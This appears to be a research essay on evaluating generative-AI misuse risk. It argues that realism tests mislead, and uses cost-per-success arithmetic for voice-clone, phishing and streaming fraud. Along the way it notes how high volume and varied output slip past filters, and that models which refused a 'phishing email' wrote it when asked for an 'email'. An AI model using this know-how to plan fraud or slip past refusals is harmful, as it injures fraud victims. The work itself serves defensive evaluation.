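In a hypothetical fraud, a fraudster calls 1,000 people using clones of their relatives' voices and asks each for $5,000. If 20% believe the voice, but half of those check before paying, the fraudster collects $500,000. With a better clone that 40% believe, the fraudster collects $1 million. If nine in ten of those who believe the better clone check, the fraudster collects only $200,000, less than the worse clone brought in when half checked.

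The Arup case fits the threshold account. The fakes had to pass as particular colleagues, but once they did, it isn't clear that sharper video would have led to more than the fifteen transfers that were made. Forged notices and payment records mostly fit too, although the threshold is higher for more careful readers. Sexual images need a recognisable likeness, but we can't tell from the evidence how the harm grows with realism beyond that point.

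Scams that clone a relative's voice are the best case for measuring degrees of realism. Tang and Groh's listeners accepted 59% of clones and 69% of real recordings, so clones that matched real recordings would be accepted about 17% more often. That gain is limited, but the listeners mostly didn't recognise the speakers. Current clones may be less convincing to people who know the voice well, and each improvement could deceive victims whom the previous version did not.

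Thresholds can also rise after a model has passed them, because people learn what to expect. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 41% of radiologists noticed without prompting that some X-ray images were AI-generated. After being warned, the radiologists told real images from fake ones with 75% accuracy. These figures measure different things, so the difference between them isn't the effect of the warning. But a finance clerk who has read about Arup is probably harder to fool than the one who took that call, and the next fraudsters may need better fakes.

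## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the seven cases, the scheme's success depends on a program, a count or a rule, and a person judges the output late or not at all.

| Case | Deciding step | Who or what decides | Binding constraint before generative AI | What AI eased | Role of realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming fraud | Plays count towards royalties | A count, plus fraud detection | Supply of songs | Number of songs | None, or at most filter only |
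| Search spam | Ranking | Ranking software | Cost of writing pages | Cost per page | Filter only |
| Fake reviews | Change in the star average | A filter and a formula, sometimes a shopper | Accounts and genuine purchases | Cost of text | Filter only; threshold for shoppers who read closely |
| Robocalls | Response to the call | Phone companies' software, then a person | Callers' time | Cost of recordings and conversations | Threshold |
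| Identity checks | Document check, or face or voice match | Software | Stolen identity documents | Matching faces and voices | Filter only |
| Flooded review queues | Entry to the queue | A duty to read everything | Effort of writing | Writing time | None |
| Frauds on a deceived person | Agreement to pay | A person | Imitating someone the victim knows | Likeness of face and voice | Threshold; perhaps continuing for relatives' voices |

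"Filter only" means that the output has to get past software but doesn't have to convince a person. Where realism matters only up to a threshold, going beyond it adds little harm, while a continuing role means that each improvement in realism deceives more people.

AI helps most when it eases the main constraint on misuse. It helped Michael Smith, who had run out of songs, and people who wanted to send curl long bug reports without writing them. Free text helped sellers who buy reviews less, because they still need accounts and purchases, and better faces helped the Hong Kong groups less, because they still needed lost identity cards. A realism test doesn't measure whether AI eases the main constraint, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

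Some of the entries are judgment calls. Robocalls were the hardest to classify, because Steve Kramer's recording had to sound like Joe Biden, while many scam calls don't need any particular voice. The seven cases aren't a random sample, so we can't use the number of rows without a human judge to estimate how common such schemes are.

### A model of the harm pathway

Expected harm is roughly

*A* × *p* × *h* × *L*,

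where *A* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt passes the automated checks, *h* is the chance that a person who then receives it complies, and *L* is the loss per success. If no person decides, *h* is 1. In a flooded queue with no filter, *p* is 1 as well, and *L* is the time an expert spends on each submission.

How real the output seems to people mainly affects *h*, but *h* is not a realism score. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which divides AI disinformation into the stages of an attack, asked participants whether a machine had written each item and whether the item was true. They recognised 58.6% of the false AI-written items as machine-made, but judged 75.1% to be false. So in at least 16.5% of these judgments, they rejected the claim without recognising that a machine had written it.

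Suppose a fraudster has $1,000 to spend and each attempt costs $1. A fifth of the attempts pass a filter, half of the people they reach comply, and each victim loses $100:

| Change | Attempts | Pass the filter | Comply | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | $10,000 |
| More realistic output | 1,000 | 20% | 60% | $12,000 |
| Attempts cost 10 cents | 10,000 | 20% | 50% | $100,000 |
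| Attempts cost 10 cents, but the fraudster has only 1,000 accounts | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | $10,000 |

Raising compliance from 50% to 60% increases the harm by 20%. Cutting the cost of an attempt tenfold multiplies the harm by ten, but only if money was what limited the number of attempts. If the fraudster can't get more accounts, cheaper output saves $900 without harming more people, so the more realistic model is more dangerous.

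The example also makes realism look weak because it starts with 50% of people complying, so even a perfect fake could only double the harm. If 1% complied at first, an increase to 3% would triple it. Realism therefore has the most room to matter in frauds that few people currently fall for, provided that people refuse because the fake is poor and not because they always check before paying.

### Where the model breaks down

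Multiplying the four factors assumes that changing one leaves the others alone, and often it doesn't.

High volume can trigger detection. Suppose the fraudster goes from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, the filter detects the extra traffic, and the pass rate drops from 20% to 4%. The harm then doubles to $20,000 instead of increasing tenfold. The drop can also be sudden, as when a search engine removes a whole site. Varied output can make detection less likely because each attempt looks unrelated to the rest, which is why Smith wanted an enormous catalogue. A model that produces more variety can therefore raise *p* at high volume even if no single item is more convincing.

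Fraudsters can also run out of victims. If they pick targets at random from a group of *M* people, and contacting someone twice achieves nothing, *A* attempts reach about

*M* × (1 − e^(−*A*/*M*))

different people. In a group of 5,000, 1,000 attempts reach about 906 people and 10,000 attempts reach about 4,323. Ten times as many attempts produce less than five times as many victims. The people they have already contacted may warn others too, which lowers *h*. In streaming fraud, dilution of the royalty pool has a similar effect on *L*.

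Cost and plausibility also affect each other. As in Cormac Herley's model of scam emails, a more believable pitch can raise both *h* and the cost per attempt, unless conversation is cheap. Cheap generation can also increase realism, because a fraudster who can afford twenty versions of a cloned voice can keep the best one. A less realistic model that costs a twentieth as much might then produce the more convincing call, if the fraudster can recognise a good clone.

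Finally, *h* has to describe the fakes that reach people. A laboratory test on the full set of fakes will understate how many people those fakes convince if a filter has removed the crudest ones, and overstate it if the filter has removed the polished ones.

### What incident studies count

The model shows what matters in each type of scheme, but not how common each type is. Two studies of reported incidents come closest to measuring that.

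*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind and its sister company Jigsaw, found the reports with a social media monitoring tool and a manual keyword search. Two of them labelled each report independently, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. The most common goal was manipulating public opinion (27%), followed by making money from products or services (21%) and fraud (18%).

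The paper describes these as shares of cases, but its table gives shares of 249 pairings of a goal with a tactic, so a case with three tactics counts three times. The pairings still show how tactics vary with the goal. Of the 45 pairings for fraud, 22 involved impersonating a real person and 7 involved scaling up or automating a workflow. Of the 51 for profit, 14 involved scaling, the most common tactic, and 2 involved impersonation. Deceiving people is therefore prominent in reported fraud, which is evidence against treating realism as a side issue.

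The other study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), covers 499 generative AI incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers trained on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and settled their differences. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms and every contributing failure. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents (40%), many of which involved deepfakes, including impersonations of executives, fabricated political scenes and sexual images. Across the whole dataset, most of the harm fell on people or organisations that hadn't used the AI system.

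Li and colleagues also added a harm they hadn't found in earlier classifications, "overburdening ecosystems". Their example is magazines that closed their online submission forms after a flood of poor AI-written stories, much as curl stopped paying for bug reports.

When a report didn't establish whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. That is reasonable for mapping what could go wrong, but it may make deception look more successful than it was, because a deepfake that fooled nobody could be recorded as having fooled its target.

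Neither study recorded the deciding step, and we can't infer it from their categories. Marchal and colleagues put fake product reviews under "sockpuppeting", which they group with realistic depictions of people, although a review affects a product's star average whether or not its author seems real. They put forged documents for identity checks, which software usually judges, under "falsification" with invented war photographs, which people judge. Adding up the "realistic depiction" categories would therefore overstate how often a scheme depends on convincing a person.

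### Why quiet fraud goes missing

Both datasets rely heavily on news coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a harm has to pass before a public database includes it. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope.

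Differences in the chance of passing each filter compound across all six. If a spectacular deepfake fraud had a 90% chance of passing each filter, it would appear in the database 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A quiet fraud with a 50% chance at each would appear 1.6% of the time. Even if the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain 34 spectacular cases for every quiet one.

Bulk fraud is easy to miss in nearly all of these ways. An honest musician whose royalties fall slightly has nothing to report, and a platform that discovers the fake plays may prefer not to publicise them. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the media favour incidents that are sensational or directly affect human perception, and that cases without a human in the loop may be under-represented. Li and colleagues make a related point about harms that accumulate. Both of their sources define an incident as a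 single event, and a loss spread over five years and thousands of people does not easily fit that definition.

An entry can also represent one harm or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They estimated that the 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The two entries for 2024 represented one conversation each. Similarly, Smith's billions of fake plays can count as a single incident, and so can one forged photograph.

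Media bias probably hides schemes that depend on realism as well as schemes that don't, which complicates the case against realism. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that scams using a relative's cloned voice get little coverage per incident, and that fraud statistics often absorb them into broader categories. Of the 389 deepfake-detection papers Raza sorted by threat, 71% concerned fake video of public figures, but the harms that grew were mostly sexual images and voice scams aimed at private people. Realism matters in many of those, so correcting the news media's preference for striking political fakes would probably increase the count of both kinds of scheme. Raza's survey covers only deepfakes, however, so it can't show how these harms compare with spam or fake plays.

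Other collections have different gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on misuse of their own models might reveal more bulk abuse, because the companies can see activity that no journalist would notice. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that these reports mix harms that occurred with harms the company prevented, and that they depend on how much the company invests in detection. A developer that bans more spam accounts than its rival may have more spam or may just be better at detecting it.

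We therefore can't say what share of misuse depends on deceiving a person. Many of the reported cases involve deception, but quiet bulk schemes are almost certainly more common than the reports suggest, and these sources don't show how much more common.

### Whether realism is a fair proxy

An evaluator could accept all of this and still defend realism tests as a convenient proxy for misuse risk, because models tend to improve in many ways at once. The model with the most convincing output may also cost the least, produce the most variety and make the fewest errors.

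The argument is strongest over long periods. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgments on real recordings and the output of 138 speech systems, and compared them with a similar study from 2021. Listeners' accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The paper interprets this as growing suspicion, not a weaker ability to hear flaws. But listeners also became worse at telling the two apart. In 2021 they called real clips real 45.6 percentage points more often than they called fakes real, and by 2026 the gap was only 35.3 points. Capable voice generators also became widely available over those years, so realism and access did rise together.

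The 2026 results also partly support the proxy within a single year. People had the most trouble with commercial voices, detecting 61.3%, and with voices from autoregressive language models, detecting 65.9%. Autoregressive models build speech piece by piece and dominate freely available software. Müller and Choong note that both kinds of system are also among the easiest to obtain. Their detection program did worst on autoregressive voices, detecting 83.7%, and on diffusion voices, detecting 84.7%, but it detected over 90% of commercial voices. A test on people would therefore have identified one of the two groups that were hardest for the software.

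Evidence from images is similarly mixed. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people and 15 of 19 AI models found ChatGPT-4o portraits harder to detect than Imagen 3 portraits. But all 19 models judged the same two generators, so their results are one comparison repeated. *MiraGe* (2025) reports that across three image generators, a detector's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 93.5% as a score for image quality rose. Three generators are very few, and the score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, not whether people take it for a photograph.

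Larger comparisons give the proxy less support. *REALIS* (2026) generated 8.39 million images and concluded that quality, as scored by programs that predict human preferences, is not a direct proxy for how hard an image is to detect. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) also didn't find the expected link between better video and harder detection. It attributed a detector's success mainly to how closely a generator's output resembles the material the detector was trained on. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that detectors were slightly better at identifying text from higher-rated language models, though those models were also the best represented in the training data.

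The proxy therefore works only if all the models being compared are equally unfamiliar to the filter's designers. In practice, designers may have studied a popular, highly realistic generator most, so an obscure one with visibly worse output could get past their filters more often.

Optimising for human judges can also make text easier for software to catch. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, showed this with GPT-2. A language model picks each word from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and a user can change how it picks:

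| How the model chose each word | People's accuracy | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the 40 likeliest candidates | 64% | 88% |
| From the likeliest candidates that together make up 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| From all candidates | 71% | 79% |

Limiting the model to 40 candidates removed the strange word choices that people notice, but it also made common words too common, which software detected easily and readers missed. The underlying model was the same in every row, so the setting that scored best for realism was the worst for getting past this detector. The human figures come from university students who had practised on ten examples, and each method supplied only 50 passages for them to judge, so small differences between the rows aren't meaningful. Current models produce far better text, but the experiment shows that fooling people and evading detection software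 can require opposite changes.

Studies of AI-generated voices disagree on how far people and detection programs miss the same fakes. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes one large experiment in which people and programs tended to fail on the same kinds of fake, and another in which programs missed robotic-sounding clips that people caught.

Price doesn't reliably follow realism either. In Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*, a comparison of commercial voice services, the highest-rated model was Eleven v4 and the cheapest was Kokoro. Kokoro costs 65 cents per million characters, so a 500-character script costs about a thirtieth of a cent. On the company's *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, where listeners hear two voices and choose the more natural one, Kokoro scores 1066 and the best model that anyone can download scores 1117.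 By the usual formula for such ratings, listeners would prefer the higher-scoring model about 57% of the time. A scheme that needs a million clear recordings and no particular speaker would probably benefit more from a lower price than from that difference in naturalness.

The correlation should therefore hold when an evaluator compares models from different years, or a developer's new model with an old one that is worse in every respect. It is likely to fail among models available at the same time, where small models compete on price and large ones on quality. It can also fail when developers tune output to please people, or when a filter relies on accounts and traffic and barely examines the content. Evaluators usually have to compare models in those circumstances, because people who misuse models choose from the ones available now.

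Differences in access can also make a less realistic model riskier than a more realistic one. A company that sells the most lifelike voice model can refuse suspicious customers or close their accounts. It is much harder to stop someone who has downloaded a slightly less natural model and runs it on their own computer.

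## Measures that follow the harm pathway

Evaluators who want a better measure than realism should start with what developers already measure. With each release, large developers usually publish a system card or model card that describes the model, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. For recent image, video and voice models, the published figures mostly show how well the developer's safeguards prevent forbidden output.

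### What developers test now

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) identifies "heightened realism" as the new safety challenge, since it could make deepfakes more convincing. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and measured the percentage that would have resulted in the user seeing one. This was 1.09% for one version of the model, 1.41% for another and 1.64% for the previous model. OpenAI didn't publish a realism score. The prompts covered sexual content, hate, politics and other areas. One broad category, "wrongdoing", may include fraud, but the card has no separate figure for fraud.

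OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video model, reports what share of unsafe content the filters block and what share of harmless content they let through. The filters blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe content across six categories. Fraud was not one of the categories, although OpenAI's rules prohibit scams. For the voice models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), testers did try impersonation, scams and manipulation, but OpenAI describes the results without giving figures.

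Google publishes less about its safety testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the types of safety test run on a video model but gives no results. Google also held back a feature that changes what people say in a video. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* gives its safety result in one sentence, which reports no decline from Veo 3.1. The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* reports that the music model blocks requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics. Michael Smith did not need to make either kind of request.

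OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework for severe risks. It tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not fraud or spam. To apply the framework to Images 2.5, OpenAI had the model draw its answers to existing written test questions, then graded the text in the pictures.

Filter tests are useful for sexual images, where producing the forbidden picture is a large part of the harm. They reveal little about schemes that use permitted output in bulk. An instrumental song or a review of a lamp breaks no rule by itself, so a filter test would count it as safe. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem with phishing messages, which trick people into opening a harmful link or revealing a password. Most models refused to write a "phishing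 email" but complied when asked for an "email". A good phishing email can differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

### Comparing a model with what people already have

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. They wrote about open models, which anyone can download, but their six steps could apply to any release:

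1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examined seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six aren't necessarily wrong, but none of them could show on its own that open models had increased the risk.

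Marginal risk changes as models and defences change. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of nonconsensual sexual images, but little risk from the automated discovery of software flaws. By late 2026, people were using AI to find dozens of real flaws in curl, so a low estimate from 2024 is a poor guide to current tools. The framework also doesn't cover unforeseen risks or how a model's benefits compare with its risks.

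Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that evaluators should also study the setting in which people use a model. They describe three layers of evaluation. For misinformation, a capability test would check whether the model produces false statements, a study of human interaction would check whether those statements mislead people in a particular context, and a study of systemic impact would look at effects on public knowledge. They consider capability tests necessary but unable to establish whether a capability leads to harm.

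A realism test falls between the first two layers. It involves people, but they judge a clip that comes without a sender or a request, and they have nothing to lose. The test therefore measures what the model can produce more than how people would respond to that output in practice.

### Uplift trials and what recipients do

In a randomised uplift trial, the evaluator assigns people by chance to do a task either with the model or with the best tools available without it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so the evaluator can attribute a large enough difference to the model. If the average result is *Y*₁ with the model and *Y*₀ without it, the uplift is

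*Y*₁ − *Y*₀.

A trial should measure the result of the step that determines whether misuse leads to harm. For example, a test of identity checks should count how many accounts participants manage to open. The participants should resemble likely misusers. Most of the 191 misuse cases that Marchal and colleagues collected needed very little technical skill, so a trial that recruits only experts would miss much of the risk.

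Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 biosecurity studies in which language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Current models are far more capable than the ones available then. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle, in which case even a large improvement in access might not lead to more attacks.

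For fraud, the best evidence comes from phishing. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the group that got a lightly adapted spam email, 12% clicked the link. In the group that got an email written by human experts, 54% clicked. The rate was also 54% for emails from an AI tool that searched the web for each person, built a profile and wrote a tailored message. When a human could correct the AI's work, 56% clicked.

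The AI emails raised the click rate by 42 percentage points compared with spam, but didn't raise it compared with the experts' email. Which comparison is relevant depends on what a criminal could do without the tool. One who could only copy old spam would gain a lot from it, while one who already employs skilled writers would gain no extra clicks.

The groups had only about 25 people each, so the AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 28 points worse than the experts to 27 points better. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a much larger experiment with a similar result. In that experiment, with 9,000 people at a large university, AI-written phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation worked as well as emails by communications professionals.

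These trials measure what recipients do, which is closer to harm than what they believe. An employee may click on an email they doubt, or never reply to one they believe. But a click isn't itself a loss, and Heiding and colleagues didn't measure how often clicks lead to theft.

A trial without a comparison group can't measure uplift. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked. This shows the emails can work, but nobody in the trial received a human-written email. The results also can't rank the models. Meta's model got 8 clicks from 91 emails and GPT got none from 33, but if every model had shared the overall rate of 4.5% per email, GPT would still have had a 22% chance of getting no clicks.

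Some newer work replaces recipients with AI judges. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), language models scored generated emails at 75–92% on personalisation, compared with 8.6% for real phishing emails from an industry archive. Scoring emails this way takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether anyone would act on them. In the 2024 trial, the experts sent everyone in their group the same email about research jobs, and it got as many clicks as the individually tailored ones.

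### Cost per success and labour replaced

Heiding and colleagues supply most of the figures needed to calculate cost per success, which has to include labour as well as money. For the chance that a click leads to a payment, they borrowed a typical rate from legitimate marketing, 2.35%, because they found no credible one for phishing. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, their figures imply:

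| Email | Clicks | Working time per email | Cost per email | Cost per paying victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 12% | 15 min | $1.38 | $510 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 min | $2.75 | $216 |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | 4 min 24 s | $0.45 | $34 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 min | $0.14 | $11 |

At an assumed value of $136 per victim, only the AI emails make a profit. The AI's emails and the experts' emails got the same share of clicks, but the AI's cost about a nineteenth as much per victim. If a different share of clicks led to payment, all four costs per victim would change by the same factor and that ratio would stay the same, provided the share is equal for each kind of email.

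However, counting half an hour of the experts' time per email is questionable, because they wrote one email for the whole group. Divided among the 24 people who received it, half an hour is 75 seconds each, which lowers the experts' cost per victim to about $10, slightly less than the AI's. The tool's advantage therefore depends on the targets being too varied for a single email. Heiding and colleagues expect shared emails to work less well on larger, more diverse groups, but they didn't test that in their trial. They also estimate that building the tool would cost $16,120 in labour, which an attacker would need 10,213 targets to recover.

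Interpreting cost per success also depends on choosing the right attack for comparison. An earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), found that ordinary mass phishing was the cheapest method, but that a fully automated personalised attack using language models cost only slightly more. An attacker who used to send spam might therefore switch, so the evaluator should compare the new attack with that spam, not with personalised emails written by hand.

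A simpler measure is hours of labour replaced, which is the time a job would take by hand minus the time it takes with the model. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) estimated that a hacker could generate 1,000 personalised emails in under two hours for $10. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write a personalised email by hand, so 1,000 would have taken roughly 560 hours. That figure exaggerates the saving if no criminal would have paid for 560 hours of work. The measure is also a poor guide to harm when something other than labour limits the scheme.

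Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a model would save propagandists money. Suppose a writer earns *w* an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, so each post costs *w*/*L*. With a model, the same person reviews drafts *α* times as fast as they could write posts. Each draft costs *c* to generate, and a share *u* of drafts are usable. A usable post then costs

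(*w*/(*αL*) + *c*) / *u*.

Since *c* is very small, the model saves money when *α* is greater than roughly 1/*u*. Someone who reviews five times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in five is usable.

Musser used wages and quotas from press reports on Russian operations to estimate an average labor cost of 44 cents a post. Musser then tried different assumptions about how fast people review drafts, from 2 to 10 times as fast as they write posts. On average, a model began to pay for itself when 25% of its drafts were usable. With 75% usable, it would save about two-thirds of the writing cost, or more than $3 million over 10 million posts.

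An evaluator can measure both *α* and *u* by timing experienced editors as they work through a batch of drafts, without asking anyone whether the posts seem human. But Musser's model covers only the cost of content. Running the fake accounts can cost more than writing the posts, just as accounts and purchases cost more than text in fake reviews.

The saving also depends on which other models are available. Musser estimated how much a developer could add to a propagandist's costs by detecting misuse and closing accounts. If the propagandist could switch to an open model that performed 90% as well, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

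### Pass rates at volume

An evaluator who measures a pass rate should test a batch as large as a misuser's, because some weaknesses appear only at scale.

The near-duplicate rate is the share of items in a batch that closely match at least one other item, according to some similarity threshold. A batch of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the batch. Suppose any two songs from a generator have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. A batch of 100 songs contains 4,950 pairs, so an evaluator will probably find no matches. A batch of 10,000 songs contains about 50 million pairs, and about 500 of them will match.

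The tester has to put as much effort into varying the prompts as a misuser would, or the generator will seem more repetitive than it is in practice. The tester also needs the platform's actual filter. A stand-in can help, but results can differ greatly between programs, as they do for identity checks. Even with the right filter, the result will be misleading if the test leaves out account age, traffic source or anything else the platform examines.

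### Reviewer minutes

To measure how much work a model creates for reviewers, an evaluator can mix its submissions with real ones, pay experts to judge them all without knowing which are which, and time each verdict. The evaluator must then multiply the average time for the model's submissions by the number a misuser could send. A model that produces 100 false reports that take five minutes each uses up 8.3 hours of an expert's time, while one that produces only 20, each plausible enough to take an hour, uses up 20 hours.

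The evaluator should count time spent on false reports separately from time spent on sound ones. curl's maintainers spent more time on AI-assisted reports after the reports became accurate, so an evaluator who measured only total time would mistake that improvement for misuse. A short paid test also can't show how many volunteers would give up after months of such reports.

### Two generators compared

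Suppose two music generators, A and B, are for sale. Listeners judge songs from A to be real 60% of the time, and songs from B 35% of the time. A song costs $1 from A and one cent from B. A fraudster has $10,000 to spend on songs, can safely play each song five times a day and earns half a cent per play. The fraudster's bots can make 661,440 plays a day, the number Smith once projected.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
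|---|---|---|
| Judged real | 60% | 35% |
| Tracks the budget buys | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Safe plays a day | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Plays the bots can make | 661,440 | 661,440 |
| Plays that earn money | 50,000 | 661,440 |
| Income a day | $250 | $3,307.20 |

B earns the fraudster 13 times as much, although its songs sound less real. The fraudster needs only 132,288 tracks from B to keep the bots streaming. Those tracks cost $1,323, which leaves $8,677 of the budget for more accounts.

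Generator A would catch up if each of its better songs could take 66 plays a day, rather than 5, without attracting attention. Prosecutors in Smith's case argued that better music helped avoid detection, but there is no evidence of an effect that large. A would also catch up if the fraudster had $132,288 to spend on songs, because the bots would then be the limit with either generator.

Now suppose that A and B are video generators with the same scores and prices as before, and a fraudster wants to impersonate a finance chief in a single call that could bring in $100,000. If the scores were also the chances that the employee would pay, the call would bring in an average of $60,000 with A and $35,000 with B, so the 99-cent difference in price would be irrelevant.

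B's low price could still make up for its lower success rate by allowing many more calls, but probably not in this kind of fraud. If the fraudster has to spend $500 researching each company, a call costs $501 with A and $500.01 with B, so each success costs $835 with A and about $1,429 with B. In practice, realism scores aren't chances of payment, and a company that always rings back would defeat both generators. But B is more dangerous for streaming fraud and A is probably more dangerous for the video call, so an evaluator can't give them a single ranking.

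### Why a measure near its limit can't rank models

When a measure nears its highest or lowest possible value, differences between models become too small to detect. Suppose people taking a real-or-fake test score 51% on one model's output and 50%, the chance level, on another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an evaluator would need about 39,000 independent judgments of each model. Telling 60% from 50% would take about 380 of each.

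Measuring action instead of belief doesn't remove the problem. Only 60 of the 101 people in the 2024 phishing trial were active, meaning they clicked the link or claimed their gift card within a week. The click rates imply that 44 people clicked, so at most 16 others were active. Therefore, at least 72% of the active recipients in the three groups that got well-written emails clicked. This left limited room for a better email to get more clicks, so two quite different models might have scored similarly.

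Filter tests are a poor way to choose between models when few forbidden outputs get through. In OpenAI's image test, forbidden images would rarely have reached the user, and neither new version differed significantly from the previous model on that measure. Such low rates are good news if they are low because the safeguards work. Musser's share of usable drafts also becomes less informative once nearly every draft is usable, because a propagandist can then save more only by reviewing faster or not reviewing at all.

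Direct comparisons can still separate models when single ratings can't, because one clip can win even if viewers would accept both as real. Google DeepMind (2026) compared the video models Veo 3.1 Lite and Veo 3.1 Fast, and Lite won 54.6% of the time over 1,000 text prompts. But such comparisons measure which output is better, and a better video doesn't necessarily do more harm.

Cost and throughput can still distinguish models whose output people find equally real, because both can keep changing after output becomes convincing. They stop mattering when something else limits the scheme. If B's songs became free, the fraudster in the example would save $1,323 but still earn $3,307.20 a day.

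### Field indicators and their denominators

Platforms can also measure misuse directly, for example as the share of plays, applications or payments that are fraudulent. This avoids the artificial conditions of a laboratory, but the share can change even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

Suppose AI songs on a streaming service get 85 fake plays for every 15 genuine ones, so the fraud share is 85%. If the service then stops recommending AI songs and genuine plays fall by half, the fraud share rises to 92%, even though the number of fake plays hasn't changed. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so comparing its fraud share with another service's could be misleading for this reason alone.

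Detection also affects the count. If a bank's software improves from catching 50% of fake identity documents to catching 80%, recorded attacks rise by 60% even though fraudsters are no more active. To estimate what it misses, the bank could investigate a random sample of the applications it accepted. If 3 out of 1,000 are fraudulent, the rate among accepted applications is roughly 0.3%, though with so few cases the true figure could be several times lower or higher.

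Neither number shows which model a fraudster used. Watermarks could help with images. OpenAI now puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, in its images and records their origin in the file's metadata. A shop that received forged photographs of broken mugs could count how many carried the watermark. But fraudsters can choose a downloadable model that doesn't add one, so the count would be most complete for the companies that try hardest to make their output traceable.

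### Ethics, secrecy and gaming

Measuring how people act often means deceiving them. Heiding and colleagues told their participants to expect targeted marketing emails, but didn't mention phishing or click tracking. A university ethics board reviewed the plan, and the researchers explained everything afterwards. The deception was probably necessary, since people who expect phishing look for it. Heiding and Lermen acknowledge that even the limited warning in the trial with older volunteers may have made them more cautious than usual.

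Even when participants consent, a test might affect people who haven't. Fake plays on a real streaming service would take royalties from musicians, and false bug reports would waste volunteers' time. Evaluators can avoid this by using a copy of the royalty system and paying reviewers to read the bug reports. Tests on a live platform need the platform's permission and a way to reverse the effects.

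Platforms have good reason to keep their filters secret, because a fraudster who knows the threshold can adjust content until it just gets through. But if only the platform knows how the filter works, outsiders can't check the platform's claims. As a compromise, the platform could run an evaluator's files through the filter and publish the pass rate as a range, such as 1% to 5%, while an independent auditor sees the details. Researchers face a similar choice about their methods. Heiding and colleagues published their results but withheld the prompt of more than 2,000 characters that produced the emails.

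Developers may also try to improve a score without reducing the risk. If the test prompts are public, a developer can tune its filter to block them and little else. Cost per success is easy to manipulate because it depends on who does the testing. A developer could hire inexperienced testers who waste most of their attempts, then report that fraud with its model is expensive. Independent testers with private prompts, a fixed budget and some experience of fraud would make both tactics harder. A company that sells fraud detection has the opposite incentive and might choose the most skilled testers it could find.

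### Checking the measures against later harm

We don't yet know whether these measures predict harm better than realism does. To find out, evaluators could score several models before release, record a ranking of how much harm they expect each to cause in a particular scheme, and compare that ranking with later losses. They would need enough models to make a correct ranking unlikely by chance. A random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five models.

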